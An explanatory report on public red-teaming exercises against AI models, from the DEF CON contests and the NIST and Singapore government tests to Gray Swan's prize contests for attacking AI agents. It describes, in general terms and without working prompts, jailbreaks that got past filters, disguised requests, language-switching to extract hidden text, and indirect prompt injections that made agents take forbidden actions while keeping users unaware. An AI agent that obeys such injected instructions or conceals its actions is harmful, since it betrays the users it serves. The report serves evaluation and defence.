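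The contest also couldn't show which models were safer. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete products with additional filters. CyberScoop reports that at least one model had few or no safeguards. The organizers had agreed to keep the models anonymous, and the data they analyzed didn't identify the companies, so a success rate of 50 percent could mean that every model failed half the time, or that half always failed and the others never did. A company would need to know which before deciding what to fix.

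### The organizers' case and the "security theater" critique

The organizers' main argument for public testing is that the people who will use AI should have a say in what counts as failure. AI companies mostly test in private, so the people who build a model also decide what it should do and whether it does it. The organizers also argue that governments and civil society groups can use evidence from public tests to write better rules.

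People from outside the companies may also know things that the companies' testers don't. Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts and culture nonprofit in Tulsa, asked one model about William H. Murray, an important figure in early Oklahoma history. The answer included praise for Murray's supposed support for Native Americans but left out his role in passing racist laws. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student from Germany, found that models' answers were more likely to present falsehoods as fact in German than in English. CyberScoop reported both examples and quoted Michael Sellitto of Anthropic as saying that a company can't red team "at scale" internally.

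Another of AI Village's purposes was recruitment. Few people in 2022 understood both machine learning and security, and its founder, Sven Cattell, hoped that a contest open to beginners would attract more. An event could serve that purpose even if participants found nothing new.

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including the 2023 contest, and doubted that such exercises deserve the weight policymakers give them. They write that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater," meaning that it reassures people without making them much safer. They criticize the vague way governments and companies use the term more than any one event. They also object that there is no agreed measure of success and that organizers don't have to publish what they found or left untested. None of the six exercises led to a decision to withhold a model,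 and it was often unclear whether the developers had fixed the problems found.

The DEF CON data only partly support the observation that hurried crowds concentrate on easy targets. The five most popular challenges, including the credit card number and faulty mathematics, drew 44 percent of the conversations. But more people tried to make a model excuse human rights violations, the hardest challenge in the table, than tried legal misinformation, where submissions succeeded more than twice as often. Thin coverage of some topics is a clearer problem. Participants held only 191 conversations about overcorrection, or about 24 per model if spread evenly.

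The complaint about follow-up is harder to answer. The organizers gave the companies the data, but AI Village now says the findings from its first two events were in formats that were difficult for vendors to use at scale. A company with 2,702 accepted conversations from a mixture of models still has to work out which ones point to a problem it can fix.

Feffer and colleagues concede that in every exercise they studied, red-teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They call for better structure and reporting, and they note that none of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and ample resources. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues defend public involvement more strongly in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). According to a summary on Digital Government Hub, they think red-teaming should go beyond technical stress tests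 and also address imbalances of power.

This reply is a persuasive defense of public testing in general, but it doesn't make the 2023 contest good evidence that any of the eight models was safe or became safer afterward. To answer that part of the critique, organizers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a flaw and then show what the developer changed.

### From bad answers to flaw reports

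The organizers of the 2024 event, Generative Red Team 2, tried to do this. They replaced the eight anonymous models with OLMo, a single open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened requests and replies for harmful content. Participants received a *model card*, which describes what a model is for and how well it performs, and the organizers offered money for evidence that the card was wrong or incomplete.

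*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days and submitted 200 flaw reports. The organizers paid $7,400 from a $10,000 prize fund. Most of the paper's authors worked for the developer, the Allen Institute, so the paper is the developer's own account.

Before the event, AI Village justified the change by pointing out that a developer can dismiss any single bad answer as a fluke. For example, one claim on the card was that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A participant who got the model to answer one such question would not have disproved that claim.

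A set of questions can provide evidence. If the model refuses 95 percent of the time and a participant asks it 20 different questions, it should answer about one. The chance that it answers four or more is only 1.6 percent, so four answers would be a good reason to doubt the card. But this calculation assumes that the participant didn't choose the questions because they had already worked. Repeating one successful prompt hundreds of times shows that the prompt works, but it provides very little evidence about toxic questions in general. The judges therefore wanted many different prompts, and came to expect at least 20.

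This approach makes the documentation as important as the model. The organizers had deliberately filled the card with ambitious claims, including that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, so participants had plenty to attack. A company could make its model look less flawed by promising less. McGregor and colleagues discuss one way to make use of this incentive, in which a developer lists the uses it has evidence for and treats everything else as unsupported. Most developers instead advertise a general-purpose model and then rule out particular uses when those prove unsafe.

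### How the judges handled 200 reports

For each report, the judges asked whether the problem was significant, whether the evidence supported the claim, and whether the behavior was inconsistent with the model card. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review.

The judges couldn't give every report a full review, so they worked in stages and spent more time on a report only if it passed the quicker checks. They sent most reports back at the first check because the flaw was insignificant. Typically, a participant had shown one example of a failure that the developers already knew was possible. The hackers were following the habits of ordinary computer security, where one working break-in proves that a system is vulnerable.

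The software recorded every prompt and reply, which prevented participants from hiding failed attempts. The judges still had to compare reports with the data, and in spot checks they found several reports whose arguments didn't match it. Participants had no tool for marking each reply as harmful or harmless, so they had to describe their results in the text of the report. McGregor and colleagues consider such a tool the most valuable thing they could add. They also suggest a reputation system to filter out people with a poor record.

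Much of the work was teaching participants, with judges and volunteers explaining in person what was missing from a report so that participants could revise it. McGregor and colleagues say the event wouldn't have succeeded without this help. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, says the judges worked nonstop all weekend to evaluate every report by hand.

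The paper doesn't give the cost of the judges' time, which could easily have exceeded the bounties. The bounties averaged $37 per submitted report. If judges had spent an hour on each of the 200 reports at $100 an hour, their time would have cost $20,000, nearly three times the total paid to participants.

The judges also needed the right knowledge, for instance to decide whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance. They consulted legal experts who happened to be available. Some replies were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and others were illegal in one country but acceptable in another. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the judges coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and sent in similar reports, most of which concerned ways around the filter.

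On the second day, the organizers required all submissions to be in English, because the judges had trouble grading replies in languages such as Japanese and Korean. This rule would have excluded a finding like Haupt's from the year before. Organizers invite a varied crowd to find varied problems, but they can use only the findings that someone on the panel can judge. McGregor and colleagues advise developers to prohibit any use of a model if they can't assess reports about that use.

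### What the two prize levels did

Participants were frustrated when the judges rejected single examples, so the organizers changed the payment rules on the first day. An interesting single prompt could then earn a $50 bounty, and a demonstration of systematic failure could earn $500.

The smaller prize kept people working, but it also rewarded them for submitting more jailbreaks that the judges didn't need. Participants could produce jailbreaks quickly once they had found a method that worked, and ten jailbreaks would earn as much as one thorough report. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required participants to show that a jailbreak caused a more general failure. McGregor and colleagues recommend keeping some reward for single examples but limiting claims.

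They illustrate the effect with a participant they call the security engineer, who earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. Farley, in *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, describes winning the same amount and is almost certainly the same person. The $2,350 came from seven $50 bounties, two $500 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work.

Farley was used to reporting faults in websites but was fairly new to language models. After an early submission, the judges asked Farley to quote the statement in the model card that the evidence contradicted, and to give a failure rate to compare with the card's. Farley went to their table to ask what a model card was and whether the reports required statistics. By the end of the day, Farley had submitted six reports and earned four $50 bounties.

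That evening one of the reviewers explained the new rules. Farley ran 20 different prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at three in the morning, but the judges wanted more data. On Saturday, AISI staff showed Farley how to use a programming notebook to send prompts to the model automatically. Farley added more prompts, including some that didn't work, and after another round of revisions the report earned $500.

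One of the two $500 reports showed that a simple way of disguising malicious requests lowered the model's refusal rate from the 90 percent stated on its card to between 66 and 72 percent. The model was answering about three times as many of these requests as the card implied. Measuring this difference required more than one disguised request, which could only have shown that the trick was possible. The Allen Institute added the lower figures to the card.

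Farley's last unfinished report failed because it lacked statistics, and there was no time left to count the results. McGregor and colleagues write that Farley would not have persisted without the early $50 payments, or reached the larger prizes without the stricter rule. Both claims are plausible, but they are based on one person's experience over a single weekend.

### The policy researcher and the imaginary law

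The prize for the best single report went to someone with different skills, whom McGregor and colleagues describe as a policy researcher with a background in testing neural networks. The winner's story matches the account in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* by Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET. Shea-Blymyer also started with a jailbreak and collected a bounty for it, but found the new rules confusing until a conversation with an organizer cleared up the difference between a vulnerability and a flaw. Shea-Blymyer concluded that the real target was the model card.

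OLMo's model card listed broad abilities and didn't mention legal advice. Shea-Blymyer remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by using ChatGPT for research, and began asking OLMo about laws that don't exist. In one prompt, Shea-Blymyer asked for a summary of an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada, supposedly for a case about food trucks. The model gave a bill number and described the bill's contents.

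These questions about imaginary laws made false replies easier to identify. Shea-Blymyer had first tried to get the model to agree with common misunderstandings of real laws, and had to read every reply closely to see whether it was wrong. Any summary of an imaginary law must be false, so the new prompts worked rather like gold questions. Shea-Blymyer submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each had worked. The judges replied that the report was promising but needed 20 different prompts, and Shea-Blymyer wrote another twelve.

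The report won because it concerned a whole category of use. The Allen Institute changed the model card to warn that OLMo might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified professional. Farley had shown that people could get around the filter on purpose, whereas Shea-Blymyer showed that OLMo could harm someone who simply wanted legal help.

But the prize-winning discovery was not entirely new. The previous year's contest had already shown that chatbots invent laws, and the Allen Institute had disclaimed legal advice in another document that participants never saw. The report exposed a gap in the model card, but correcting the card didn't stop the model from answering legal questions. McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning makes harm to responsible users much less likely, but they give no data on whether people read it or act on it.

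Other findings were more useful for improving the system. While processing the reports, the judges discovered that the event's version of WildGuard was more permissive than they had intended. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer. Many of the reported flaws reflected this setup, so they may not apply to other systems that use the same two models. Participants also found jailbreaks that the developers hadn't accounted for, and McGregor and colleagues expect later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit. Unlike in 2023, the developer knew exactly which system had failed and had a public document to correct, which answers part of the complaint about follow-up.

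### What the events can show about novices

Neither event was a test of untrained people. DEF CON attracts security professionals, and the published results aren't broken down by occupation or experience. In 2023, SeedAI brought 220 students from 18 states, who would have been a natural comparison group for the professionals, but the organizers' slides contain no separate results for them.

The anecdotes from 2023 suggest that security experience gave people little advantage with the easier challenges. An eleven-year-old got a chatbot to give directions to a volcano that doesn't exist, while a participant with 20 years of experience in hacking contests told CyberScoop they had struggled. Persuading a chatbot is more like deceiving a person than breaking code. But reporters choose memorable stories, and two examples can't show how beginners and experts compared on average. Some complete beginners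 could probably make the chatbots of 2023 say something false within an hour, but that doesn't mean they could find a failure the developers didn't know about.

The 2024 event required skills that few participants had at the start. McGregor and colleagues write that DEF CON attendees weren't used to assembling a body of evidence for a specific flaw, and that "several" understood the task by the end and produced good reports, which is a small number out of 495 participants. Farley learned to write a flaw report in a weekend, but already knew how to investigate a system and report what was wrong with it. Shea-Blymyer knew how to test neural networks and had studied the risks of AI. Both also had help from experts.

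A retired teacher or a nurse might notice a flaw that other testers would not think of, and could perhaps document it with the same coaching. Nobody tested this at DEF CON. Shea-Blymyer concluded that evaluations need subject-matter experts, including lawyers to judge legal advice, because they are best placed to recognize what could go wrong.

### Plans for a third event

For DEF CON in August 2025, AI Village planned Generative Red Team 3, which would pay bounties to people who could show that an evaluation was incomplete or contained errors. The organizers of the 2024 event had assumed that the evaluations behind the model card were reliable, but some turned out to be faulty, which AI Village considered a deeper problem. Participants would submit their findings as data and code that a developer could rerun, which would also make them easier to use than conversation transcripts.

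AI Village announced its third event with the claim that a large crowd working together can find problems better than a few experts. The two earlier events had not tested that claim, because no team of experts examined the same models under the same conditions. The group's program page still describes the third event as about to run online, and lists no results from that event and no event for 2026.

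## Government-backed public tests in the United States and Singapore

The testers at DEF CON had traveled to a hacker conference. In the fall of 2024, two governments recruited more widely. NIST, the US standards institute, took part in an online exercise open to any adult US resident, and Singapore brought in testers from nine Asian countries. Humane Intelligence, one of the nonprofits behind the 2023 DEF CON contest, helped run both.

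### An open call as an audition

The American exercise was part of a NIST pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). According to Kennedy and colleagues, 457 people enrolled to test three models in September and October. They tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, false or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and plot spoilers from a film and television guide.

These tasks stood in for more serious risks. NIST (2025) told participants that spoilers represented private, proprietary or dangerous information. A recipe that ignored an allergy represented failures of personalization, such as harmful bias, and a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu represented false information stated with confidence. Anyone can safely be given such tasks, and most people can recognize a spoiler. But developers may guard dangerous information far more carefully than spoilers, so success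 with spoilers doesn't show that the same people could extract dangerous information.

Kennedy and colleagues don't say how many attacks worked, but NIST has published some results for the whole pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST tested seven applications from five organizations, using short lists of fixed prompts, volunteers who used the applications normally, and red teamers. The table shows example scores for one application per scenario on whether it broke its rules. Higher scores are worse, and the maximum is 10.

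| Scenario | Fixed prompts | Normal use | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 3.00 | 3.42 | 3.87 |
| Television spoilers | 5.00 | 3.26 | 5.40 |
| Meals | 5.33 | 2.50 | 4.24 |

As expected, red teaming exposed more rule-breaking than normal use in all three scenarios. In the travel and spoiler scenarios, it did only slightly better than the fixed prompts, and in the meal scenario, where the list had just eight prompts, it did worse. This is weak evidence because each scenario had only one application, but it suggests that organizers should try a cheap list of fixed prompts before they recruit a crowd.

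A list covers only the problems its author thought of. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes a NIST official as saying that human testers can reveal impacts "not known ahead of time." NIST's questionnaire asked red teamers whether they had produced harmful results outside the assigned scenario, which is a simple way to collect unexpected results.

Humane Intelligence and an undisclosed US government partner selected testers from the online exercise's 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise in late October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. The testers attacked office software from four developers and judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide for testing. About 40 people took part over two days and found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept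 a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

The organizers never published the report on the exercise. A participant who helped write it confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and The Decoder attributes the decision to reported political pressure. Without the report, outsiders can't check whether the 139 findings were serious or new.

An open call can find good testers without looking at their credentials if the audition is long enough. Suppose that 23 of 457 participants have a talent for red teaming and succeed at 60 percent of the challenges, while everyone else succeeds at 20 percent. If each person tries ten challenges and the organizers invite those who solve at least six, they will invite about 15 talented people and 3 others, raising the share of talented people from 5 percent to 84 percent. If each person tries only three challenges and must solve them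 all, the organizers will invite about 5 talented people and 3 or 4 others.

CAMLIS is poor evidence that such testers are novices. Kennedy and colleagues say the selected group came from a broad range of backgrounds and disciplines, whereas The Decoder calls the participants AI researchers. The available accounts also don't compare the selected testers with conventionally recruited experts. And because an audition finds people who are good at the tasks it sets, it may miss a dietitian who would notice dangerous advice for kidney patients but is bad at extracting television spoilers.

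### Singapore's test for local stereotypes

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) invited its first group of testers for their knowledge of a culture and did not expect them to be able to attack a model. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) gives the usual headline figure of over 350 participants from nine countries. That total combines two groups listed in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025): 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, who met in Singapore in November 2024, and 308 people from seven of the countries, who took part online in December.

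Before the event, the experts discussed and voted on which stereotypes mattered most in their countries, starting from the categories in an existing bias test designed for English speakers in the United States. The Indian team added caste. The Vietnamese team chose age, but was concerned about prejudice against young people, because Vietnamese society gives more respect to the old. A team that relied on the American test would have missed caste and might have looked for the wrong kind of age prejudice.

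Participants tested four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. Each country tested three of them under code names. IMDA asked participants to behave like ordinary users and avoid hacking tricks. They could send up to three prompts per attempt. They earned the most points for succeeding with a single prompt, because IMDA wanted to reuse the prompts in an automated test. Participants flagged replies they considered biased, and annotators accepted or rejected each flag.

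| Session | Replies flagged | Flags accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

As at DEF CON, these percentages leave out attempts that participants didn't flag, so they are not attack success rates. Annotators accepted 60 percent of the invited experts' flags overall and 61 percent of the online crowd's. But the experts averaged about 30 accepted flags each in four hours, compared with about 6 per online participant over twelve days. The expert average is based on 45 red teamers, because each country's team of six included one annotator, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report*. The crowd seems to have been as good at recognizing bias but to have put in less work per person. This comparison is rough, because the two groups came from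 different sets of countries and IMDA's detailed analysis covers only the in-person event.

### What the language gap means

IMDA takes the higher acceptance rate in regional languages as a sign that safeguards may work less well outside English, but warns that other factors could explain part of the difference. One is that IMDA's own staff graded the English replies, while an annotator from each country graded the others. The local annotators may have caught insults that the staff would have missed, or they may have been more lenient. Participants also worked in English first, so by the second session they had more practice and could reuse their best prompts.

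The University of Tokyo reports that the teams from India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore found it easier to get harmful answers in English, while the other five found it easier in their own languages. But IMDA's acceptance rates suggest that harmful answers were easier to get in Indonesian and Malay than in English.

A fairer test would send every model the same questions in both languages and have the same bilingual people grade the replies. This would be expensive. Grading was the most difficult part of the project, according to IMDA, whose *Stress-testing AI* (2025) explains that annotators had to be proficient in both English and the regional language. Annotators received half a day of training, but those at the in-person event found it hard to finish grading in the time available. Some wanted a scale instead of a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful." In one borderline case,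 the model suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. A participant flagged this as a lack of regional inclusivity, but many Indians look for a partner from a similar culture. With one annotator per country, one person's view of such cases could change a country's result.

Many of the accepted flags may not show bias at all. The most effective approach was to make the model choose from a short list, such as which of two groups commits more crime. IMDA suspects that models sometimes just picked the first group named. If so, a participant could collect any number of "biased" answers by changing the names. Repeating each question with the order reversed would reveal this, because a biased model would keep choosing the same group.

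IMDA planned to use the data to build benchmarks for cultural bias, since human testing and grading took so much work. In 2025, Kennedy and colleagues, who include an IMDA official, wrote that Singapore was still pursuing this work. Such a benchmark could be the most lasting benefit of the exercise, because developers could run it on every new model. They would first have to remove the forced choices that don't measure bias.

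### Local knowledge and skill at attacking

The best argument for recruiting local people is that they know things a central team doesn't. In the challenge, for example, a Thai participant gave a model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. People often use the idiom for someone clever or experienced. A tester who didn't know the idiom couldn't have devised this test or noticed that the answer was wrong.

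Other successes needed little local knowledge, such as asking which region of South Korea has the prettiest people. The Thai participant was an invited expert, so that example shows the value of local expertise more clearly than the value of ordinary residents. Testing the claim about residents would require comparing residents, local scholars, and a central team with translation software, all given the same models and the same amount of time. An open call is also only one way to obtain local knowledge. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes a safety test in Singlish, Malay and Tamil that researchers built themselves.

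Singapore's second challenge, in January 2026, gives more evidence about attacking skill. IMDA invited more than 80 people from 14 countries, including AI researchers, security specialists, linguists and sociologists. After a training session, they had three hours to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications, each in an English and a regional-language version. Participants had to submit the exact text, so nobody needed to judge whether an attack had worked. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), everyone solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six people solved all of them.

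Knowing another language sometimes made up for a lack of skill. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed over an hour and 58 techniques to get the text from an application in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked immediately. IMDA also sorted the attacks into four types and calculated success rates from all attempts. Three types succeeded more often in regional languages, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Attacks that relied on social and cultural norms, where local knowledge should have helped the most, succeeded less often in regional languages (26 percent) than in English (38 percent).

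These results suggest that the applications were weak in some languages, but they do not show that the testers had special cultural insight. An automated attacker with good translation could probably exploit much of the same weakness. It would have more trouble judging whether a reply insults someone in Thailand, so local people may be more valuable as judges and question writers than as attackers.

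### How instructions steer the testers

Organizers can waste participants' local knowledge by telling them what to look for. IMDA's guide for the 2024 participants contained many worked examples, most of them about women at work or in school. Gender bias made up 26 percent of the accepted flags, more than any other category, and IMDA suggests that this breakdown could help developers decide which safeguards to strengthen. But gender bias also made up 26 percent of all flags submitted, so it ranked first mainly because participants submitted more flags about it. The examples may have prompted those submissions, although five of the nine countries had also ranked gender among their main concerns.

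Feffer and colleagues (2026) measured how large such effects can be by having an AI attacker follow many versions of real instructions. The instructions in the 228 exercises and methods they reviewed differed in thirteen ways, including length, use of examples and whether they defined harm. Some organizers just told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others listed detailed categories of harm. Each simulated attack was a single refined prompt, and it succeeded if an AI judge scored the reply at least 6 out of 10. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

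Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4 percent when they did not. The success rate was lower when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1 percent) than when they did not (18.7 percent). Short and long instructions had higher success rates (18.0 and 19.2 percent) than medium-length ones (14.9 percent). Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

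The evidence is stronger for the effects of the type of harm and how precisely it was described, which the researchers chose, than for the effects of examples and definitions, which came with the five original sets of instructions. Some other difference between those five sets could explain the results for examples and definitions. The attackers were also AI systems, so any effect on people is an inference. People might respond more strongly than a program, by copying the examples, or less strongly, because many would skim a long guide.

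Feffer and colleagues conclude that organizers should publish their instructions along with their results. If participants in a public event find few failures of a certain kind, the model may be safe in that respect, or the instructions may have directed them to look for other kinds.

### Who sets the agenda

Kennedy and colleagues also justify public tests on democratic grounds, as the DEF CON organizers do. They argue that a test run with a public body gives citizens and civil society a say in how companies develop and use AI. They add that such tests can help small companies that can't afford their own red team.

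Singh and colleagues, who interviewed practitioners and observed three public events, are more skeptical about how much say the public gets. They object that participants can only evaluate systems that companies have already built. A participant can show that a hiring assistant prefers men, but the event gives them no way to argue that employers shouldn't use one. They ask whether such events protect the public or use it as a resource. They want testers to start from the harms people experience in daily life, and to look beyond prompts to the organization that builds a model and the society that will use it.

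By this standard, Singapore did better than the United States. Its experts chose which stereotypes to test, although IMDA had already chosen stereotypes as the subject, whereas NIST wrote its three scenarios itself. The public didn't learn the results of the CAMLIS test, so a government partner doesn't guarantee that a test will inform public debate. IMDA published its methods, results, limitations and recommendations for developers, but its report doesn't record any changes to the four models.

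Singh and colleagues see more promise in public events as education, because participants learn how models fail and can then use them more carefully. That is plausible, and organizers could check it by testing participants' knowledge before and after an event, as Farr and colleagues did with birdwatchers.

Neither government has made open calls its standard method. Singapore's 2026 challenge was by invitation only. In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has worked with Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions. The center helped plan the analysis and arranged to receive data on the participants' attacks. It values such contests because they show what dedicated attackers can do against models that already resist well-known attacks.

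## Prize contests for attacking AI agents

Gray Swan's contests pay people to attack *AI agents*, which are models that can use other software to do things such as read email, edit files or place orders. Because participants work online for weeks and automatic judges score most of their attacks, the contests have produced far more data than the DEF CON and government events, including data on how much each person contributes.

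In the first contest, held in September and October 2024, 631 participants made 100,000 attempts against 25 models, according to Gray Swan. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 contests and over $1 million in prizes. The table shows three of these contests. The figures for the first two come from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

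| Contest | Participants | Models | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | almost 2,000 | 22 | 1.8 million chats | over 60,000 | 3.5% |
| Results published March 2026 | 464 | 13 | 271,588 chats | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| November 2026 | 4,508 | 26 | 5.7 million messages | 157,308 | 2.8% |

### Who enters

Gray Swan ran the spring 2025 contest with AISI, the UK government's testing institute, which sponsored it along with several AI companies. Anyone could register. Gray Swan set aside $5,000 of the $171,800 prize pool for beginners, offering $100 to each of the first 50 to succeed, according to the contest's rules page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. It also offered the ten people with the most successes a fast-tracked job interview at Gray Swan or AISI. Gray Swan (2025) reports that 161 people won cash.

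Although the contest was open to beginners, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls the participants "expert red-teamers." Gray Swan described the entrants to its first contest as hackers and bug bounty hunters. Other contests have attracted similar people. The winners of Microsoft's contest to attack an AI email assistant came from security firms and universities, and *LLMail-Inject* (2025) lists them among its authors.

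The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). The lawyer was a skilled amateur, but Gray Swan's leaderboard lists usernames instead of occupations, so we can't tell from it how many other successful participants were amateurs.

### How judges score an attack

Participants attack agents identified by code names and try to make each one break a particular rule. In the spring 2025 contest, AI judges gave immediate verdicts, so participants could revise a failed attack while it was fresh in their minds. They could appeal verdicts to human experts at AISI and its American counterpart.

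Appeals correct only the cases where the AI judge rejected a good attack, because participants have no reason to report that it accepted a bad one. Wrongly accepted attacks therefore stay in the count unless somebody checks them separately. When the researchers later built a benchmark from the successful attacks, they first filtered them with a stricter AI judge.

The contest published in March 2026 relied less on AI judging. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program first compared the agent's actions with the forbidden one, such as inserting a particular line of code. An AI judge then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it kept the user unaware of what had happened. The program's result is hard to dispute, but the AI judge's check depends on the passing score of 7, which Dziemian and colleagues chose from experience with earlier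 contests and did not test on the new data.

The passing score matters because the second check excludes many attacks that did real damage. A user whose agent has deleted their files would probably consider the attack successful, whatever the agent wrote afterward. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16 percent of attempts, and about 53 percent of those attacks passed both checks, so the official attack success rate against the model was 8.5 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24 percent of the attacks that caused the forbidden action passed both checks.

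### One contest, several success rates

In the March 2026 results, an attempt is any chat in which a participant tried an attack. It became a submission only if the participant, after seeing the agent's reply, asked for a verdict. Participants made 67,634 submissions, so the success rate depends on which number goes in the denominator:

- 8,648 successes / 271,588 attempts = 3.2 percent
- 8,648 successes / 67,634 submissions = 12.8 percent

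The higher figure leaves out most of the attempts that participants could see had failed, as the acceptance rates at DEF CON did.

The spring 2025 contest has a similar discrepancy. Gray Swan's counts for the 22 models add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, or 3.5 percent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall rate of 12.7 percent, defined as successes per user session, but doesn't explain how a session differs from a chat. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou, one of the researchers, describes the results both as 100 percent success against all the agents and as one violation in 25 chats. Both can be true because the 100 percent means that every model broke every targeted rule at least once, which is much less surprising given an average of more than 80,000 chats per model.

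The November 2026 contest counts each message, rather than each conversation, as an attempt, so the decline from 3.5 to 2.8 percent in the first table is not evidence that models became safer.

Even within one contest, the gap between two models can depend greatly on the measure used. The next table shows five measures for the models with the lowest and highest success rates in the March 2026 results.

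| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| At least one successful attack | Yes | Yes |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |
| Attempts that caused the forbidden action | about 2% | about 16% |
| Attempts that passed all the checks | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Successful attacks from the whole contest that worked when replayed | 2.5% | 45% |

One of NIST's key findings is the result in the first row, that participants found a successful attack against every model. This is useful to anyone who thinks an agent is immune, but it doesn't show how much the two models differed. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude by the official success rate, and about eight times as vulnerable by the share of attempts that caused the forbidden action.

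These figures don't measure the chance that a real attack would succeed. Participants could read the agent's earlier conversation with the user and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a criminal usually wouldn't have. The organizers had also asked developers to turn off any extra filters protecting their models. Participants chose which models to attack and could reuse an attack that had worked elsewhere, so the rates partly reflect their choices.

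### Why a success may fail when repeated

A model's output is partly random, so the same attack can work once and fail the next time. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. Many failed even on the model where they had first worked, though for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again.

When people try many attacks once each, some of the successful ones will fail when repeated. Suppose participants try 1,000 different attacks once each. Twenty of these attacks work 90 percent of the time, and the other 980 work 2 percent of the time. About 18 of the reliable attacks and 20 of the unreliable ones will succeed, so more than half of the successes will be luck. If the organizers repeat these 38 attacks, about 16 of the reliable ones will work again, but probably none of the unreliable ones will. A developer who receives thousands of successful attacks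 should therefore run each one several times before deciding what to fix.

Successful attacks also differ in how informative they are. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time against each of the other models. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Claude Opus 4.5. A few dozen successes against the hardest target may be more useful to developers than hundreds against an easy one, although simply counting successes weights them equally.

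A large count can also include the same attack many times. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies used against the same model in the same scenario, but an attack with one word changed still counted as new. They found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. Participants may have kept finding new weaknesses, or they may have kept reusing attacks that already worked. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, warns that a larger count may hide repetition. Zorz also describes research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack.

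Under the spring 2025 rules, each person could earn credit for only one success per model and task, which discouraged repetition. The contest also offered $10,000 for finding harmless requests that agents wrongly refused. This is useful because a developer could otherwise do well in the contest with an agent that refuses almost everything.

### A crowd or a few experts

In the contest published in March 2026, the 50 most active of the 464 participants made about 88 percent of the attack attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. Most models were attacked by only 130 to 160 people. The contest depended on its most active participants about as much as Zooniverse projects do.

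The figure of 88 percent applies to both attempts and successes. If the same 50 people led both lists, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and differed mainly in how long they kept going. They may still have been more skilled, since they could have spent more of their time on the hardest models.

The most broadly effective attacks are better evidence of individual talent. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of successful attacks that had nearly the same wording and worked in at least three scenarios. Each of the four leading groups came entirely from a different person, and nine people contributed to the fifth. The largest group, 63 attacks by one person, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

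The search method probably exaggerates this pattern. The researchers looked for texts with nearly the same wording, and someone who finds a good attack and reuses it will produce many of these. Several people who had the same idea but worded it differently might not appear as a group. The result shows that individuals can find very powerful attacks on their own, but not that only four people in the contest could have done so.

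In the spring 2025 contest, the top five participants tied with 924 successes each, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The theoretical maximum was 968 (22 models times 44 tasks), but two models joined late, so these five had probably beaten everything available to them. If so, any one of them could have shown that nearly every model failed at nearly every task. The almost 2,000 other participants could still have added different kinds of attacks and a better estimate of how hard each model was to beat.

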